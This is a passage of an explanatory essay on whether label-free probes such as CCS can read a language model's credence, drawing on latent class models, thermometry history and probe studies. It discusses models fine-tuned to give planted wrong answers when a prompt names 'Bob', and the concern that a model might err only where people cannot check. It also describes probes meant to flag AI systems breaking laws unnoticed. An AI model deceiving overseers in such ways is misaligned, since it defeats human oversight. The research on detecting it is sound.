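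With a fourth signal, there are more facts than unknowns, so the engineer could use the spare facts to check whether independence holds. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated how well such checks work. They generated results for four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors among ill people, in 504 settings with 1,000 data sets each. They then fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence and looked for pairs of tests whose results it failed to explain. Their main method flagged the pair with shared errors 12.1% of the time and the pair with no shared errors 64.9%.

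One of their settings shows how this happens. All four tests were 90% accurate and half the people were ill, so with independent errors every pair would have agreed on 82% of people. Shared errors raised this to 87% for one pair. The model fit the extra agreement by assigning those two tests higher accuracy, which brought their predicted agreement to 86%. That fit also required a prediction of 79% for the two unrelated tests, which actually still agreed on 82% of people, so the check wrongly identified the unrelated pair as the source of the problem.

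Collecting more data did not solve the problem. The model's 95% intervals for the detection rates of the two dependent tests contained the true values about 18% of the time overall, and only about 5% with 5,000 people. The checks sometimes worked, mainly when the two unrelated tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones, but an engineer without labels wouldn't know whether this was the case.

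Statisticians have also built models that allow for shared errors, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes several kinds. Each shared error adds unknowns to the model, and Okkaoglu and colleagues note that allowing every pair of tests to share errors generally leaves too many to estimate. They prefer that researchers use knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones depend on each other. Researchers have that knowledge for a skin test or an X-ray, but nobody can yet say in the same detail what a CCS probe responds to.

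### What the signals have in common

If all the conditions hold and the estimates are exact, the estimates describe how well each signal tracks a hidden division of the questions into two groups. The engineer calls one group "really unsure", but the calculation does not depend on that name.

The tuberculosis tests have the same limitation. Both the Mantoux and the Tine detect a skin reaction to tuberculin, a substance made from the bacteria. Someone who has been exposed to the bacteria can react without being ill, and would tend to test positive on both. The hidden group that Hui and Walter's method finds may therefore be people who react to tuberculin, some of whom don't have the disease. The estimated false-alarm rates of 0.7% and 1.6% would then understate how often the tests flag people without the disease. The comparison with 362 proven cases couldn't reveal this, because it included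 no healthy people.

Signals from a language model could likewise agree because they all detect which questions call for a cautious answer. The engineer would calculate low error rates, which would be correct for detecting those questions, but she could not use them to determine whether the model was also in doubt.

She also can't judge a hedge from two groups alone, because placing the alloy question with the doubtful ones doesn't show whether the model's credence is 0.52 or 0.7. The boundary between the groups would depend on the cut-off she chose for each signal, and CCS readings have no fixed scale.

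### Whether all measurement begins in a circle

One reply is that this standard would have ruled out the thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar circular problem. To read temperature from a column of mercury, you need to know how mercury expands as it warms, but finding that out seems to require a thermometer. Scientists solved this gradually, starting with the feeling of hot and cold. They looked for events that seemed always to happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling, and used each set of instruments to correct earlier ones.

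In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed, so he preferred air. The comparison didn't prove that air expands evenly with temperature, but it gave him a reason to reject mercury without knowing the true temperature.

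The engineer can reject probes in the same way, by repeating the method and checking whether the results agree. CCS can fail this test because its result may depend on the random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem's calculation has no starting weights, so repeating it would give the same result and is not a useful test. Changing the wording of the prompts would be closer to what Regnault did, and the probes on Chinchilla were also sensitive to wording.

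The analogy is weaker at the starting point, because people could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice before they had any thermometer. They knew which end of the scale was which and had a rough check on every instrument. Nobody can sense a model's confidence, and the nearest substitute is what the model says about itself, which the engineer already doubts. She could use questions that the model almost certainly can or can't answer as fixed points, but she would need outside knowledge to choose them.

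There was also better evidence that thermometers were measuring one thing. Hot and cold objects left in contact settle at a common temperature, and temperature helps predict when materials melt and how much pressure a gas exerts. Tran's signals, by contrast, moved in different directions during the same conversation. In the closest equivalent to a physical prediction, Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by changing its activations. Because they intervened in the model, their evidence doesn't depend on two signals agreeing, but it could not separate confidence from caution.

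Thermometry also had instruments that worked in unrelated ways. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns, which were too hot for mercury thermometers, by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Later researchers used the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air and the amount of ice a hot object could melt. All three methods gave much lower temperatures, which showed that Wedgwood's figures were far too high. Using more clay would only have repeated his error, just as adding more probes on the same activations could repeat a wrong reading.

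## Anchoring a probe with labels from other questions

An engineer who can't tell which of her unlabeled signals tracks the model's confidence may still have labels for other questions. Nobody knows whether the new alloy will survive fifty years in seawater, but she can look up how older alloys held up over ten years, or check simple statements such as "Sixty is larger than forty". She could use these questions to train a probe or choose between probes, then apply the probe to the question about the new alloy. Her method would then depend on labels, even though she has none for that question.

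### The assumption behind the transfer

Let f(x) be the probe's output on a statement x, and c(x) the model's credence in it. Training on labeled questions brings f(x) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The engineer needs f(x) to equal c(x) for statements about the alloy. This follows only if the model believes the labels, its activations encode credence in the same way for the labeled questions and the alloy questions, and the probe measures intermediate credences as well as extreme ones.

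A model may not believe the labels used to train a probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label the statement false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no such belief. A probe trained on that label would learn to output 0 (false) for an activation that reflects the model's ignorance.

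Middling credences are a bigger problem. People mostly have labels for easy questions, where a capable model is usually sure, so the probe may see few examples of doubt. Suppose it gives every true easy statement log-odds of 2, every false one −2, and the alloy 0.5. The usual supervised loss for a true statement is −log p. Multiplying all the log-odds by a constant has this effect:

| Log-odds multiplied by | Output for a true easy statement | Supervised loss | Output for the alloy |
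|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.82 |
| 10 | Above 0.9999 | Below 0.0001 | 0.99 |

If the probe makes no mistakes on the easy questions, even a supervised loss keeps falling as the outputs become more extreme, as the loss of contrast-consistent search (CCS) does. The easy labels then help determine which answer the probe favors, but not how confident its outputs should be.

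Hedging could also stop a probe trained on easy questions from working on hard ones. If training penalised wrong answers heavily, it may have changed the model's activations most on hard questions, where wrong answers were most common. The probe's training data would then contain no examples of the kind of activation it is used to classify.

### Ways of using easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested several ways of anchoring a probe with labels from other questions. In one, called easy-to-hard training, they fitted a supervised probe to statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it unchanged to harder tasks. Adding other sets of simple statements made little difference in their early tests.

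They also trained probes on both kinds of data at once, with a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_CCS(hard questions, no labels) + λ L_supervised(easy questions, with labels),

where λ sets the weight of the easy labels. This removes the ambiguity over which end of the probe means "true". Reversing a probe leaves the CCS loss unchanged, but if the probe gave 0.95 to a true easy statement, reversing it raises the supervised loss on that statement from 0.05 to 3.0. The sum does nothing for doubt, however, since the CCS part still penalises outputs of 0.5 and the supervised part contains only targets of 0 and 1.

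The researchers also tried combining many probes. Even if the most salient feature in a dataset is political leaning, one of the next hundred directions may be truth. They took a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA components.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes to the ensemble one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. A weight of −1 reverses the probe, so one that agreed on 30% of examples then agrees on 70%. This prevents the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them respond to a professor's opinion, the ensemble will too.

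The alternative is to weight each probe by how well it ranks the easy statements:

weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance, but many chance-level probes can together outweigh it. If one probe out of 128 had an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest had 0.5, the best probe would have 30% of the total weight. The size of each probe's scores also matters, because the researchers did not put them on a common scale. Performance got worse when they gave every probe's scores the same variance.

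### Partial gains

The probes that resisted political leaning in the tests with distracting features were ensembles of PCA components, but they did not resist it on readers' comments.

Easy-to-hard training did best on a task about computer security. Canavan and colleagues collected 3,438 sequences of ten commands, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. The malicious sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Since real attacks are rare, the researchers trained the unsupervised methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe was not trained on these sets, so their balance could not affect it. In Llama 3.1 70B, it separated safe from malicious sequences with an AUROC of 0.87.

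No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. This includes the combined loss, so adding unlabeled commands to the easy labels made the probe for the larger model worse. The easy-to-hard probe was not reliable either, since it reached only 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B, while CCS trained on a balanced set reached 0.75. A flaw in the task could also have affected any of these scores, because 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did.

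In the experiment that mixed mathematics with politics, none of these methods solved the problem of doubt, and the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions worse than the best methods did. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles and combined training only partly reduce the problems they tested, and that no method reliably handled all of them.

### Failures without a warning

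Canavan and colleagues could report these failures because they had held back the right answers. Nobody has the right answers for a task beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that if the method doesn't work, nobody may find out until it fails catastrophically.

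Labels on other questions reduce this risk only to the extent that those questions share the difficulties of the disputed one. If an engineer's probe is right on 98% of a thousand settled questions about metals, more such questions would narrow the uncertainty around 98% but would not measure the probe's accuracy on fifty-year forecasts. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets built to contain the expected difficulties. They add that a method could pass all their tests and still fail in use, because real tasks may contain difficulties that nobody foresaw.

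### Questions that are uncertain by construction

To check how a probe reads doubt, the engineer would need questions about which she knows how unsure the model should be.

Games of chance are the simplest source of labels. If a prompt says that a coin is fair, a model that understands it should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. If the prompt says that seven of the ten balls in an urn are red, the model's credence in drawing red should be 0.7. By varying the chances, the engineer could check a probe's whole scale without observing any outcomes. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) uses ten prompts with known chances, but it examines the token probabilities of GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model rather than probes on activations.

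CCS can pass the coin test even with random weights. If the engineer used only a hundred nearly identical coin questions, subtracting the group means would leave almost nothing, and both halves of every pair would have log-odds of about b. The averaged reading would then be about ½[σ(b) + 1 − σ(b)], which is 0.5 whatever the probe detects. To rule this out, she would have to mix in questions with known answers, such as whether a two-headed coin will land heads, and check whether the probe gives the two coins different readings.

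A probe could still pass by responding to the word "fair". The alloy question doesn't contain that word, and it involves a different kind of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with an unfamiliar coin. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you couldn't predict the next toss, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If you have tossed it only a few times, you are also unsure whether it is fair. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more tosses would reduce. A model's uncertainty about the alloy is at least partly epistemic, because better knowledge of corrosion would reduce it.

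*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses prompts about a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads to separate the probability a model assigns from the amount of evidence behind it. If every chance of heads is equally likely initially, the probability that the next toss lands heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after fifty in a hundred. One more head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second. A probe that correctly outputs 0.5 in both cases would not show whether the model has a lot of evidence that a question is evenly balanced or almost no evidence about it.

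### Invented places and later events

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true, so they labeled it "neither". They tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Three kinds of probe, trained only on true and false statements but able to abstain, still often labeled the invented statements true or false with confidence. The probes also transferred poorly between topics.

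Probes trained on all three labels did much better, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, separate from true and false. If so, a model's doubt may not lie halfway along the direction that CCS looks for. They did not test CCS, but they list it among the methods that assume a single axis. They also note that an output of 0.5 can mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe can't separate true statements from false ones on that topic.

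An output of 0.5 may not be right for an invented statement. Someone who had never heard of Staakess would still doubt that it lies in any one named country, because most pairings of a city with a country are false. A low output for the statement and a high one for its negation could therefore be an accurate reading of the model's credence. A probe trained to recognise "neither" could also be responding to strange names, whereas the alloy question contains only familiar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as a substitute for real ignorance.

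*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) provides some evidence from more natural questions. It reports that a linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations, and that a classifier trained on one dataset worked on others. But a question counted as unanswerable if the accompanying passage did not contain the answer. This is easier to detect than the limits of a model's own knowledge.

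Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, extended the three-way probe and treated "neither" as suspended belief. For each claim that a model seemed to believe, they measured how often the probe still supported it when the text began with "Given" followed by another claim the model did not reject. They then compared claims that had equal support when presented alone, challenging the models repeatedly in conversation. Claims with less stable support moved more on average in 83.3% of model-topic combinations. This links the probe to behaviour, but it also means that two beliefs that both read 0.9 can differ in how easily the model gives them up.

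Events that occur after a model's training data ends come closest to providing a known reference value for a probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using them in future work. An engineer could record a probe's outputs now and check them once the outcomes are known. The model can't already know these outcomes, but that doesn't establish how confident it is, since it can reasonably be confident about next year's weather in the Sahara. If the probe assigned 0.95 to 100 events and only 60 happened, either the probe overstated the model's confidence or the model was overconfident and the probe measured its confidence correctly.

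A probe could also separate settled facts from recent events without detecting uncertainty, if the model's activations record how recently it learned about each topic. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that linear probes could distinguish entities from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probes.

These questions are more useful for ruling out a probe than for confirming one. If a probe outputs 0.95 for heads on a fair coin, it is almost certainly not measuring the model's credence, but an output of 0.5 could also come from a probe that has instead learned to recognise questions about chance, invented names or recent topics.

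### Models with planted errors

Researchers can also train a model to say something other than what it has learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to give the right answer when the prompt named Alice and an answer produced by a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

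Their hardest test imitated an overseer who can check only easy questions. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. They measured the share of the gap that each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to follow Bob's answers set the floor, 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on the correct answers with Alice in the prompt set the ceiling, 0.87.

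| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on the differences within pairs | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so the activations still contained much of the information missing from the answers. The two label-free methods recovered less, even though the researchers used labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". These methods did far worse when trained on the whole unlabeled mixture, as their designers intended (last column). One possible reason is that mixing Alice's and Bob's questions adds consistent features unrelated to truth, as "Banana" and "Shed" did.

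CCS also depended heavily on prompt wording. In Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt format with at least ten varied ones cut the share of the gap that CCS recovered in the hardest test from 67% to −1%, slightly below the floor. The supervised probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. CCS recovered 52% when the varied formats all ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?"

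Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags suspicious answers without correcting them. They fitted it to the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector might help an engineer notice that a hedge comes from an unusual internal process, but it would not measure the model's confidence.

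A planted error differs from a learned hedge in two ways. The questions Bob gets wrong have known right answers, so the researchers could score a probe without knowing how confident the model was. For a hedge, they would need to know that. Training also required the quirky models to give the right answer whenever Alice appeared, so it favored models that kept computing it. A model trained to hedge about every long forecast may not need a definite estimate to produce its answers, and may never form one.

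The name in the prompt marks where the errors occur, but a model that hedges out of habit may do so without any such marker. Mallen and colleagues raise a related concern that a model might always use a process that does not track truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. They also fine-tuned the models lightly, by training a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the supervised probe's recovery in the hardest test fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared, although CCS improved from 53% to 58%. A closer substitute would be a model trained to answer plainly for Alice and hedge for Bob, on some questions it knows the answer to and some it doesn't. Its answers to Alice would then give a rough record of its doubt.

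### What is left of the label-free claim

If labels from other questions set a probe's direction or scale, the probe works without labels only for the disputed questions. The same is true of a supervised probe trained on easy questions. The case for a label-free method then depends on whether the unlabeled questions add information that the labeled ones don't provide.

In these experiments, adding unlabeled examples often made the results worse. CCS recovered less from the quirky models when trained on the full mixture, and the combined loss did worse than easy labels alone at finding malicious commands in the larger model. The PCA ensembles were an exception, since they succeeded with political statements. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

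Mallen and colleagues did find that a supervised probe could do well on Alice's easy questions and then, especially in later layers, reproduce Bob's errors on the hard ones, while CCS and PCA rarely did this. How well CCS and PCA ranked Alice's easy questions was a good guide to how well they would rank Bob's hard ones, so an overseer with a few labels could tell which of these probes to discard. The overseer would have to discard many, because they often did poorly on the easy questions. Mallen and colleagues suggest building a supervised probe that also tends to ignore context, which would keep this advantage but need labels for training. The relationship they found concerns AUROC, which measures only ranking, so even a probe that did well on the easy questions could have the wrong scale for judging a hedge.
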